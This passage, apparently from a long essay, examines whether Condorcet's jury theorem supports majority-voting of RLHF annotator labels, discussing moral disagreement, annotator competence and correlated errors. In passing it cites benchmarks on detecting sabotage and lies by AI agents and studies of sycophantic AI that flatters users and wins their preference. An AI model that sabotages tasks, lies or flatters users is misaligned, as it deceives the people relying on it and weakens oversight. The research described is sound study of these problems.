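Robinson describes three ways to respond to moral disagreement: treat people's opinions as evidence of the moral truth, look for a fair compromise between them, or apply a moral theory or principle and largely ignore the details of the disagreement. Condorcet's theorem can support only the first, and only if there is a moral truth.

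Some critics deny that there is a correct answer. Duncan Black's objection to treating election results as correct or incorrect would apply to preference labels. The political theorist Russell Muirhead has raised a similar objection to Hélène Landemore's claim that democracies tend to find right answers. He thinks democracy is valuable because its procedures are legitimate. If these critics are right about the charity question, a vote of 60 to 40 for answer A shows what 100 people think but is not evidence that A is correct.

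Dietrich and Spiekermann reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the theorem does not require strong claims about the nature of morality. Moral facts need not exist independently of human minds, hold for every society or belong to the natural world. Constructivists hold that people create moral facts, for instance through shared agreements, and such facts would be enough if they predate the vote. A legal verdict can likewise be correct under a law that people wrote themselves.

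This reply widens the range of moral questions that the theorem could cover, but it probably leaves out many of the questions on which a vote would be most useful. A society may have a settled view on whether to help a bully humiliate a classmate but none on how much people must give to charity, and where it has none, annotators have no existing moral fact to discover. A panel drawn from two societies may also answer to two different standards, so no single fact would make the majority right. And if moral facts are constructed, the competent annotators are those who understand the society's principles. The question they answer is then close to the question of what the community accepts, although a community can accept a practice that its own principles condemn.

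Other theorists defend the idea that votes can be right or wrong. Joshua Cohen was an early proponent of epistemic democracy in 1986, as were Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn. In its classic form, the view is that voters express beliefs about the correct decision and that democracy is valuable partly because it tends to reach such decisions. Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, argues that democracy is valuable partly because it applies intelligence to the question of what should be done. He acknowledges the worries that political questions may have no correct answers and that, if they do, a wise elite might seem better placed to find them. *Politics Must Get it Right Sometimes* (2016), a reply to Muirhead, contends that fair procedures alone cannot make a democracy legitimate.

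These arguments concern the authority of governments, and they do not show that any particular moral comparison has a correct answer. Someone can also believe in correct answers without accepting Condorcet's theorem. Estlund rejects its assumption that voters are competent and considers it "too shaky a basis" for democracy. According to *Epistemic Democracy and Its Critics*, some epistemic democrats claim only that democracies make better decisions, because "truth" seems too strong a word. That weaker claim still requires a standard that makes one decision better than another.

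Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, consider what the theorem could contribute to choosing an AI system's values, and compare letting the people affected decide with leaving the decision to experts on ethics. Reasonable people disagree so deeply about ethics that we should be unsure what is right, whether there is a single right answer, and whether anyone could find it. This uncertainty is a large part of the case for democracy, because if nobody can show that a system's values are correct, giving everyone a say might justify them instead. But anyone who makes this argument and then appeals to Condorcet has to assume that there is a fact about which values are correct.

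Steingrüber and Baum present this as a possible tension, and it is not a contradiction. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that the charity question has a correct answer and that it has none. Five annotators, each right 60% of the time if there is a correct answer, split three to two for A. If the split doesn't change the developer's view of whether a correct answer exists, the chance that A is correct is 30%, that B is correct 20%, and that neither is 50%. The vote still gives the developer some reason to prefer A, but the developer can't tell the minority that A is probably correct.

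The objection also loses some force if a constructed fact is enough, because Steingrüber and Baum write about an objective fact. A developer who is unsure about the foundations of ethics can still be fairly sure that a society has settled some questions. But the deep disagreement that motivates the democratic approach suggests that many important questions remain unsettled.

Their other objection is that advocates of expert rule can use the theorem too, by giving votes only to experts. On Condorcet's formula, five independent experts who are each right 72% of the time produce a correct majority 86% of the time, compared with 84% for 101 members of the public who are each right 55% of the time. A larger public panel would be more accurate than the five experts, but the expert panel could grow too. The theorem therefore favours the public only if its numbers make up for any difference in competence,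 or if its members share fewer mistakes than the experts do. Expert rule also requires someone to identify people who are right about ethics 72% of the time, when there are no agreed answers to check them against.

According to a summary by the research group MINT, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) finds that RLHF provides neither sufficient evidence nor political legitimacy for morally controversial outputs. Steingrüber and Baum think this expects the wrong thing of RLHF, which they see as a technique for putting values into a system, with labels that could come from either experts or the affected public. On that view, an appeal to the theorem has to rest on who the annotators are and what they know, since the training method does nothing to make them right.

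### What the annotator likes

The choice between the two answers about the birthday party, one excited and one neutral, can also be a matter of taste. If each annotator picks the tone they enjoy, two annotators who choose differently are like the skier and the snorkeller. Each could be mistaken about their own preferences, but there is no shared fact for the majority to be right about. Any authority the majority's choice has must come from who the annotators are, as in the third of Coyne's models.

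The developer might instead use the same labels as evidence of which tone customers would enjoy, or which one the company's designers would choose. A label can then be wrong as a prediction about customers, even though it cannot be wrong as a report of the annotator's taste. Coyne thinks tone is largely the company's decision because it owns the product, though annotators may know more about customers' preferences.

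Even an annotator's own taste may be too unstable to count as a fact that a label could get right or wrong. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged some pairs of responses again after three days and preferred the same response in only 68% of 75 comparisons. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some labels record no preference. People asked to rate a routine greeting may answer just because the task requires it, and on unfamiliar moral questions they may form a preference on the spot. If a preference did not exist before the question, the label cannot be right or wrong about it. When the team removed highly inconsistent annotators from its data, the majority judgment of whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

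### How one question becomes several

Most comparisons involve more than one of these things. In the rice example, the short answer might be more accurate and the long one friendlier. Under the audit instructions that put correctness first, the short answer should win. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), annotators had to judge content rather than presentation, so the friendly tone would not count but the extra advice about containers might. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants chose the answer they would prefer to receive, so any quality of the answer could count. An annotator could faithfully follow each of these three sets of instructions in turn and give the same pair different labels.

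The instructions often leave annotators to choose the standard. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. InstructGPT contractors had instructions to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne notes that a contractor could not tell from this whether to apply company policy, community standards or a personal view. Coyne suspects that such confusion partly explains why annotators often disagree.

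An ambiguous question can also make competent annotators look incompetent. Suppose 40% of a large pool takes "better" to mean more accurate, and 80% of them correctly choose the short answer about rice. The other 60% take it to mean friendlier, and 90% of them correctly choose the long answer. The short answer then receives 38% of the votes (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1). A big enough panel from this pool is almost certain to choose the long answer, and a developer who wanted accuracy would conclude that most annotators had been wrong, even though most had correctly answered the question as they understood it.

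Annotators sometimes judge a different question from the obvious one. Suppose answer A correctly states who won the 2020 US presidential election and answer B declines to discuss it. B does not deny that fact, so annotators who choose between the answers are deciding whether an AI system should take a position on a politically charged subject. Coyne regards this as a question of democratic legitimacy.

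Asking about each quality separately removes some of the ambiguity, but it can change the result. Here five annotators compare two answers on accuracy, clarity and tone, and each prefers the answer that wins on at least two of the three:

| Annotator | Accuracy | Clarity | Tone | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | B | B |
| 2 | B | A | B | B |
| 3 | B | B | A | B |
| 4 | A | A | A | A |
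| 5 | A | A | A | A |
| Majority | A | A | A | B |

A wins on every quality by three votes to two, yet B wins the overall vote by the same margin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar choice for groups that judge connected claims. They can vote on a conclusion directly, or vote on its premises and derive the conclusion from the results. Roughly, the better method asks people about what they are competent to judge. If annotators are good at spotting errors and awkward sentences but poor at weighing them against each other, separate votes on each quality are more likely to identify the better answer.

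Coyne recommends separate labels for separate qualities, each with its own annotators, instructions and aggregation method. Experts might judge the dose of a medicine, while a representative sample judges offensive language. Somebody then has to decide how to weigh accuracy against tone. With a single overall label, each annotator makes that decision privately, and the dataset does not record it.

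## Are paid annotators right more often than wrong?

On some comparisons, most annotators pick the wrong answer, and adding labels to those makes the majority vote less reliable. A developer who relies on the theorem therefore needs evidence that the annotators are right more than half the time.

Even if annotators are right more often than wrong across a whole dataset, majority vote can make the labels less accurate on some comparisons. Suppose annotators are right 90% of the time on four fifths of the comparisons but only 30% of the time on the rest, where something in the text misleads them. Their average accuracy is 78%. A majority of five is right 83% of the time, but accuracy falls back towards 80% as the panel grows, because nearly all the ordinary comparisons are then labelled correctly and nearly all the misleading ones incorrectly. On the misleading comparisons, going from one label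 to five cuts accuracy from 30% to 16%.

### What can serve as a check

The majority's own verdict can't show whether the majority is right. The alternatives are answer keys, experts and the developer's own researchers.

The strongest check on annotators' accuracy is to compare their labels with an answer key, but some answer keys are themselves made by majority vote. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared online workers' judgments of factual claims with "golden" labels, each the majority verdict of three people with special training in fact-checking. The team reviewed some of these verdicts by hand and found them very accurate. Still, if the trained checkers tend to make the same mistake, the key records that mistake as the truth.

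Experts know more than crowdworkers, but they are hard to find and they disagree too. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that handle images, reports that finding people able to judge knowledge-heavy answers was a key challenge. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional support written by AI systems. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 on how much a reply soothed the user but only 0.40 on how much it endorsed the user, so a single expert's ratings would be a poor reference for judging endorsement. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that a company that hires experts to check its annotators must then find a way to assess the experts.

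Annotators' own claims to expertise may be a poor guide to their accuracy. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people could tell if "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who had declared expertise in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for other crowdworkers and 80.8% for local students with a relevant background. The recruitment platform's description of expertise probably didn't make clear that the researchers meant linguistics. The result is a reason for caution about the screening for InstructGPT, where, as Coyne notes, applicants assessed their own ability to identify sensitive speech about different groups.

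Researchers' labels are the right standard if annotators are supposed to extend the designers' judgment. For any other purpose, researchers are just additional annotators, though perhaps more careful ones.

A developer can sometimes set an upper limit on annotators' competence without an outside standard. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who judged the same pairs twice preferred the same response 68% of the time. If each pair had a correct answer, they were right at most once on each of the 32% of pairs where they changed their minds, so their accuracy over both rounds was at most 84%.

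### What agreement with OpenAI's researchers shows

In OpenAI's 2020 project on summaries, using three labels instead of one raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, short of the 81% that Condorcet's formula predicts if the researchers were always right. They can't always have been right, because *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that on one subset they agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Suppose instead that labelers and researchers were equally accurate and erred independently. A labeler and a researcher then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

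$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.72$$

The solution above one half is p ≈ 0.83. Three such labelers produce a correct majority 92.5% of the time, and that majority agrees with a researcher in 0.925 × 0.832 + 0.075 × 0.168 ≈ 78% of cases, close to the observed 77%. Labelers also agreed with one another 72% of the time, as expected if they were about as accurate as the researchers.

This calculation implies that the labelers were right five times out of six. But it uses only agreement rates, and the equation has a second solution, p ≈ 0.17. Every agreement rate would be the same if everyone picked the worse summary 83% of the time. That is implausible for the whole dataset but could be true of part of it, and such shared errors would inflate the estimate. Suppose labelers and researchers alike chose the worse summary 83% of the time on one fifth of the comparisons, and the better one 83% of the time on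 the rest. The predicted agreement rates would still be 72% and 78%, but the labelers' real accuracy would be 70% and the majority's 75%.

A shared convention would also produce these agreement rates. The team gave labelers detailed instructions, explained the researchers' choices on some practice comparisons, and kept the labelers who agreed with the researchers often enough. Labelers may have learned what makes a summary good, or only what this team liked. In an earlier OpenAI project with less contact between the two groups, labelers favoured summaries that copied sentences from the source, and the researchers thought the resulting summaries were fairly poor. Closer contact made the two groups agree more, but agreement rates can't show that either group's judgments became more accurate.

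Agreement also varied with the difficulty of the comparison and the skill of the labeler, from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries from the same trained model. If labelers err independently and at the same rate, these agreement levels correspond to accuracies of about 77% and 92%. When the researchers discussed comparisons among themselves, their agreement rose to about 95%. Discussion may have exposed oversights, or some researchers may have given way to others.

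In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) found that 22 annotators split 11 to 11 on one pair of summaries, while all 22 chose the same summary from another pair in the same data. For the first pair, the best estimate of competence is one half whichever summary is better, so more labels would not help. Gooding and Mansoor argue that agreement depends heavily on how much the two summaries differ in quality. They also cite earlier research in which crowdworkers' ratings of summaries did not correlate with experts' ratings.

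### How annotators score against reference answers

More recently, Jain and colleagues compared paid workers' judgments with reference answers. They recruited 475 people through Prolific, a platform for finding research participants, and asked them to judge sentences written by Google's chatbot. The workers could use the web for research. Across 1,918 sentences, individual judgments were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of about five or six people was right 80.6% of the time.

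These workers were right more often than wrong overall. But if five people judged independently, each with a 75.1% chance of being right on every sentence, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. Some sentences were probably much harder than others, and the answer key may contain errors.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested a wider range of tasks. They collected judgments from 416 Prolific workers on eight datasets with reference answers. Working without AI help, the raters achieved the following accuracy:

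| Task | One rater | Vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising unsafe plans by AI agents (SafeAgent) | 83% | 85% |
| Answering factual questions (FACTS) | 71% | 80% |
| Judging four statements about a culture (CulturalBench) | 60% | 71% |
| Detecting sabotage by AI agents (SHADE-Arena) | 56% | 61% |
| Choosing the reply that a user had preferred (Attune) | 47% | 46% |
| Detecting lies by AI models (Liar's Bench) | 46% | 47% |
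| Questions about bias and fairness (Diff-Aware) | 38% | 38% |
| Reasoning problems (BBEH-Safety) | 36% | 40% |

Voting helped most where individual raters did fairly well and hardly at all on several tasks where they were right less than half the time. The reasoning problems are an exception, probably because many allow several wrong answers, so mistaken votes can be split among them, as in List and Goodin's version of the theorem. The team chose datasets that AI models found difficult, so the low scores are weak evidence of how often annotators err in ordinary labelling.

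The Attune task is the closest to preference labeling. Raters chose between two replies, and the reference answer was the choice of the person who had taken part in the conversation. Raters matched it no more often than they would have by guessing. This is a problem for developers who treat strangers' labels as evidence of what particular users want. It doesn't show that the raters misjudged quality, since the reference records one person's preference and the raters saw less of the conversation than that person had.

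The same project accidentally showed the benefit of collecting more responses when raters are competent. The raters without AI help at first looked too accurate on the factual questions because older data included about seven of their responses per question, while the groups with AI help had about three. The team removed the older data to make the comparison fair.

Annotators can have high average accuracy even if almost all of them get certain items wrong. For *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback* (2025), three crowdworkers classified each of 977 items of user feedback. They were right about 85% of the time, and at least two of the three were right on 88% of items. All three were wrong on 4.2% of items, but this would have happened on fewer than 0.5% if every item had been equally easy and the workers had erred independently. So on some items, most workers would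 probably have been wrong no matter how many the researchers had hired.

Expert checks also suggest that unanimous labels are much more likely to be correct than split ones. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), one expert labelled 120 TikTok comments as anti-immigrant or not, without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 96.3% of the comments the crowd had labelled unanimously and 71.8% of the others. The theorem predicts such a gap if the crowd is competent and the expert is right. But the unanimously labelled comments may be the easy ones, on which an expert and a crowd would agree anyway.

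Few studies have checked people's preferences between two answers against correctness. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), eight people made 96 comparisons between pairs of conversations and rated 39 of the pairs equal. In the other 57, their preference matched an automated correctness score 41 times, or 72%, with a confidence interval from 59% to 82%. The researchers took this agreement as evidence that the automated score was sound, so it can't also establish that the people were competent unless there is independent evidence for the score.

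### Comparisons on which most annotators err

The clearest case of competence below one half is people's judgment of plausible falsehoods. In an experiment for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants saw an AI system's answers to factual questions. Without explanations or sources, they agreed with 67.2% of the correct answers and 78.2% of the incorrect ones. They were also quicker and more confident when the answer was wrong. Their accuracy when the AI was wrong was therefore 21.8%, and a majority of five independent people with that accuracy would be right only about 7% of the time. Because the researchers deliberately picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test got right, the experiment shows that such questions exist but not that they are common.

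Annotators' confidence will not reliably reveal these errors. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI assistants argued for answers that researchers had assigned them, some of which were false, in conversations that averaged little more than a minute. On questions where participants started out unsure, their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy fell from 50% to 47%. A developer who kept only the labels annotators felt sure of would keep many of these mistakes. The assistants also gave arguments, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a confident tone.

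Ordinary conversations can mislead annotators too, though perhaps not often. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked 50 conversations and found only 12 responses with factual claims. Nine of those contained at least one error, usually a believable one, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author. Two users had picked the option with the most mistakes. One person took correct replies about the safety of COVID vaccines for propaganda, while an expert on Italian comics questioned the model until it made something up. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that most everyday comparisons don't depend on facts and that when they do, users often miss errors.

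Annotators can miss errors in long or heavily referenced answers. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators rewarded dense answers with many references, even when the references were irrelevant or not credible, and overlooked contradictions and factual mistakes. If annotators share this habit and the extra detail is false, adding more of them would make the majority more likely to choose the wrong answer.

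The evidence on flattery is more mixed. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments in which participants rated flattering responses about 9% higher in quality than other responses. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes 500 people talking to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI system, after which 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful. Their choice is a valid report of which system they liked talking to, but it becomes misleading if a developer records it as a judgment of which system gives better advice.

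Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people whose choices went into Anthropic's training data tended to prefer responses that matched their beliefs. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined that data and two other public datasets. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often appeared where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Flattery therefore seems to distort some labels without making most annotators wrong.

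On specialist subjects, untrained annotators may apply a different standard from experts. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowdworkers' ratings of emotional support with those of trained experts. The median kappa was 0.33, and the crowd gave higher ratings on 18 of 21 qualities. Averaging more crowd ratings would not remove this difference, but asking the crowd to compare two replies might, if it is equally generous to both.

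In medicine, the choice of annotators can decide whether they are right more than half the time. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) describes a study in urban India in which people read conversations with two fictional chatbots, Verity and Max. Among the more educated participants, 64% preferred Verity, compared with 28% of the less educated. One participant dismissed Verity's advice to rest as "too passive", and people widely expected medical advice to end in some treatment. If Verity's advice was better, adding annotators would make a majority vote more likely to be right in the more educated group and less likely in the other.

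### Competence on moral questions

These checks are hard to apply to a question such as whether a well-off person must give up her holidays and donate the money. If annotators agree with one another on 72% of moral comparisons, they could be right 83% or 17% of the time, as with the summaries. On factual questions, a developer can rule out the lower figure with a sample of items that have reliable answers, but no such sample exists for disputed moral questions. A developer could use undisputed ones, such as whether to help a bully humiliate a classmate, but annotators' success on those would be weak evidence that they are right about the charity question. A developer also can't assume that moral competence never falls below one half, since majorities in many past societies accepted slavery.

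Moral experts are hard to identify. If a developer selects people because they give the right answers, someone has already decided what the right answers are. Coyne interprets Anthropic's choice of crowdworkers who wrote well as a search for people who think well about complex questions. But careful thinkers still disagree about charity, so careful thinking can't guarantee that an annotator will be right more than half the time.

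A developer can test some of the abilities that moral judgment draws on, such as whether annotators know what a donation would achieve and whether they give the same verdict when only the names in a story change. Annotators who fail these tests have less credible moral judgment, but an annotator could pass them all and still give the wrong weight to other people's needs.

Coyne also draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position affects what they can know. On this view, members of a group can often foresee harms to themselves that outsiders miss. Suppose a joke would harm a minority that makes up a tenth of the annotators. If members of the minority recognise the harm 90% of the time and everyone else 40% of the time, average competence is 45%. The larger a representative panel is, the more likely its majority is to miss the harm. A developer could check for this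 mistake by finding out how the joke affects the minority, but that would not settle whether the harm is serious enough to make the joke wrong.

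## Are annotators' errors independent of one another?

Paid annotators usually work alone and never see each other's labels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against concluding from this that their errors are independent. People who have no influence on one another can still make the same mistakes if something else influences all of them.

The annotators in the earlier example are right on 90% of ordinary comparisons but only 30% of the misleading fifth, or 78% overall. If a developer learns that one annotator got a comparison wrong, the chance that it is misleading rises from 20% to 64%, and the chance that a second annotator got it right falls from 78% to 52%, although the two have never communicated. A majority of five is right 83% of the time, but would be right 93% of the time if their errors were independent.

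Correlations between annotators' errors are usually positive. If one annotator is right about an item, their shared influences probably helped on that item, so the others are more likely to be right too.

### What annotators have in common

The encyclopedia lists three kinds of common cause: shared evidence, shared habits of thought (such as a common language or method), and shared surroundings, such as noise or heat. A labelling project has its own versions of these:

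| Common cause | A mistake that several annotators could share | What might weaken the link |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines and worked examples | Misreading the same clause, or copying an accidental pattern in the examples | Different examples for different annotators |
| Interface and answer order | Clicking the answer on the left when tired | A separate random order for each annotator |
| Similar backgrounds | Missing an insult that only outsiders to the group would notice | Recruiting from several groups |
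| A misleading feature of the text | Trusting a confident tone or a long list of references | Time and tools for checking facts |
| The same AI assistant | Adopting the assistant's error | Rules against using it, or different assistants |

Answer order is one of the few sources of correlated error that a developer can remove with very little effort. Suppose annotators are right 80% of the time when they pay attention, but click the first answer without reading on a fifth of items, and the better answer comes first half the time. If everyone sees the answers in the same order, each annotator is right 84% of the time when the better answer comes first and 64% when it comes second, and a majority of five is right 86% of the time overall. If each annotator sees a separate random order, individual accuracy still averages 74%, but the majority is right 89% of the time.

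Shared errors caused by the text are much harder to deal with, because every annotator has to read it. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025), a paper on statistical analysis with human-coded data, states that independence would require each coder's mistakes to be unrelated to the others' and the text to influence the labels only through its true label. A preference for long answers violates the second condition, because length then affects the labels regardless of which answer is better. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates the influences on a label into those of the item, the annotator and the context. A larger panel averages out the quirks of individual annotators, but not the errors that a deceptive item causes across the whole panel.

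### The effective number of votes

A standard formula from survey statistics converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones. Record each label as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let r be the average correlation between two annotators' scores. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short derivation. If each of n annotators has competence p, the share of right labels in the panel has the variance

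$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)r\bigr]$$

With independent votes, the variance would be p(1 − p) divided by the number of votes. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

For five annotators and r = 0.3, this is 5 / 2.2, or about 2.3. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/r but never exceeds it:

| Annotators | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
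|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 11 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 101 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Ceiling | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

At r = 0.3, then, adding a hundred annotators to a panel of three adds the equivalent of less than one and a half independent votes. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found the same pattern for numerical estimates with correlated errors and described the upper limits as remarkably low.

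The effective number measures how much information the panel's average contains. It does not determine how often the majority is right. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) credits Serguei Kaniovski with showing that panels with the same competence and the same pairwise correlations can have very different accuracies. Here are two panels of three. In both, each annotator is right 60% of the time and r is 0.3, so both have 1.9 effective votes:

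| Annotators who are right | Panel X | Panel Y |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 26.4% | 43.2% |
| Exactly two | 50.4% | 0% |
| Exactly one | 0% | 50.4% |
| None | 23.2% | 6.4% |
| **Majority is right** | **76.8%** | **43.2%** |

Three independent annotators would produce a correct majority 64.8% of the time. Panel X's majority is correct more often than that, and Panel Y's is correct less often than a single annotator. No real panel is likely to resemble either, but they show that a developer cannot calculate the majority's accuracy by putting 1.9 into Condorcet's formula.

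The effective number also depends on what a researcher uses the panel for. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, calculated it in several ways for the same 32 AI judges on the same task. The panel was worth 2.3 human labels for estimating how people's opinions are split, but 4.2 by a measure of how varied its errors were.

### When a correlated majority still beats one annotator

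Correlation weakens the case for voting without necessarily destroying it. In 1992 Krishna Ladha proved a lower limit on the majority's accuracy that requires only the voters' average competence and the correlations between pairs of them. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, restate the theorem. For annotators of equal competence above one half, it can be written with the effective number of votes:

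$$P(\text{majority is right}) \;\ge\; \frac{(p-\tfrac12)^2}{(p-\tfrac12)^2 + p(1-p)/n_{\text{eff}}}$$

The lower limit on the majority's accuracy rises with annotators' competence and with the effective number of votes. The majority is guaranteed to beat a single annotator when this limit exceeds p, the single annotator's accuracy, which happens when the effective number is greater than p²/(p − ½)². For annotators who are right 75% of the time, this requires more than nine effective votes, and so an average correlation below 1/9 and a fairly large panel.

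This guarantee is very conservative because it has to hold for the worst pattern of errors that fits the correlations. For five independent annotators with a competence of 0.75, it guarantees only 62.5% accuracy, while the majority is right 90% of the time. A panel that fails the test may therefore still be worth having. In the example with misleading comparisons, r is about 0.34 and five annotators have only 2.1 effective votes. Ladha's limit guarantees about 49%, but their majority is right 83% of the time, compared with 78% for one annotator.

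That example resembles a model Ladha published in 1993, in which a shared influence varies from case to case and votes are independent once that influence is fixed. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* reports that in this model the majority still outperforms an individual under broad conditions, though its advantage shrinks as the correlation between votes grows. Whether annotators remain competent once the shared influence is fixed is a separate question.

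Negative correlation, where one annotator's mistake makes another's less likely, would help the majority vote. If exactly three of five annotators were right on every item, they would average only 60% accuracy, but the majority would always be right. A developer would probably struggle to arrange this with people who read the same texts under the same instructions.

The theorem's result for very large groups can also hold when voters' errors are somewhat correlated. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves that a suitable voting rule still becomes almost certain to pick the right answer if the average covariance between voters becomes small as their number grows. This could happen in a country where people are influenced mainly by a few friends. It is less plausible for annotators, because everyone who judges a pair reads the same two answers, however many annotators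 there are.

### How correlated are human labels?

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gives one of the few recent estimates for human annotators. The data came from three tasks with 100 human labels per item. In two, people judged how one sentence relates to another, such as whether one contradicts the other, and in the third they chose between two hypotheses. Ten human labels were worth 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 independent votes respectively, about twice as many as a panel of nine AI models. These figures imply correlations between annotators' errors of 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16, so five people would be worth between three and four independent votes.

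The true correlations may be higher, because Kohli counted a label as an error only if it differed from the majority of the 100. When most people made the same mistake, their labels counted as correct. The estimate also treats annotators as interchangeable, so it leaves out any extra tendency of people with similar backgrounds to make the same mistakes.

Errors look less independent when labels are compared with an outside standard. In *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback*, all three crowdworkers were wrong together far more often than independent workers would have been. Their error rates imply a correlation of roughly 0.35. At that level, three workers are equivalent to fewer than two independent voters, and five to about two. Neither this project nor Kohli's asked people to compare chatbot answers, so a figure such as 0.3 for preference labels is only a reasonable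 guess.

Correlation also changes how much we should trust a unanimous panel. If five independent annotators with a competence of 0.78 agree, they are right 99.8% of the time. In the example with misleading comparisons, where average competence is the same, a unanimous panel of five is right 93% of the time, so its error rate is more than thirty times as high. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels made by people and AI models, accounts for this by estimating the probability that the current label is correct together with the probability that the judges share a persistent bias. It updates both when a new judgment arrives, so agreement can count as evidence that the label is correct or that the judges share a bias.

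The evidence on instructions comes mostly from projects in which crowdworkers wrote text. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) examined the examples researchers gave workers for 14 datasets. On average, 72.7% of a dataset's examples shared one dominant pattern, usually a phrase of two to four words, and in 10 of the 14 datasets the pattern appeared in more than half of the examples. Workers can easily notice and reproduce such a pattern. The equivalent for preference labels would be a set of worked examples in which the better answer is also the longer one. Annotators might then separately conclude that they should reward length.

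Instructions can both improve labels and make them more correlated. Detailed guidelines like those of Röttger and colleagues remove mistakes where the guidelines are right, but where they are wrong or easy to misread, annotators tend to make the same error, and a vote will not expose it.

### When annotators ask the same AI assistant

In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers were using language models to produce text. More recent figures suggest that this has continued. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, cite a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific said they used language models for open-ended questions. They also surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-written responses. The figure was 60% among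 those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that less experienced researchers may miss such responses. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents said they had used AI for parts of their own answers.

About a third of the researchers who had noticed AI use reported that several workers had submitted very similar text, which is the kind of dependence that matters for a vote. All these figures concern writing, though, and an annotator who only has to click on one of two answers has less reason to use AI. Someone paid by the task might still be tempted to use it when the answers are long or technical. A developer would find this hard to detect, because a click has no writing style, and unusual speed would be one of the few clues.

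A classical model of an "opinion leader" shows how much damage copying could do. Each voter copies the leader with some probability and otherwise relies on a private judgment. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) describes a recent version in which these private judgments are independent, there can be more than two options, and competence can vary. Let the leader be an AI assistant, and suppose that the assistant and the annotators are each right 75% of the time:

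| How often each annotator copies | One annotator is right | Majority of five is right | Majority of a huge panel is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| A third of the time | 75% | 85% | 87.5% |
| Half of the time | 75% | 81% | 75% |

Copying doesn't change any individual's accuracy here, so a developer who checked annotators one at a time wouldn't notice it. If annotators copy the assistant a third of the time, each is as likely to be wrong as right on the items the assistant gets wrong, so even a huge panel does no better than a coin toss on those items. If they copy more often, a huge panel repeats the assistant's verdict. Pivato describes a general result of this kind by Franz Dietrich and Christian List. If all voters rely on a small set of unreliable sources, no number of voters can make the group more reliable than those sources.

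Copying a better judge may make the majority more accurate despite the loss of independence. If the assistant were right 95% of the time and annotators copied it half of the time, a majority of five would be right 95% of the time instead of 90%. On many factual questions, a current AI model may well be that much better than an untrained annotator. But the developer could get much the same labels directly from the assistant at far lower cost. And if human labels are meant to catch AI models' mistakes, annotators who copy a model will miss many of them.

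### Paying people to agree

Developers often check annotators by comparing their labels with those of other annotators or of the researchers. Coyne asks whether someone who gives too many unexpected answers should be removed from the pool. If pay or continued work depends on agreement, an annotator has a reason to report the answer others expect.

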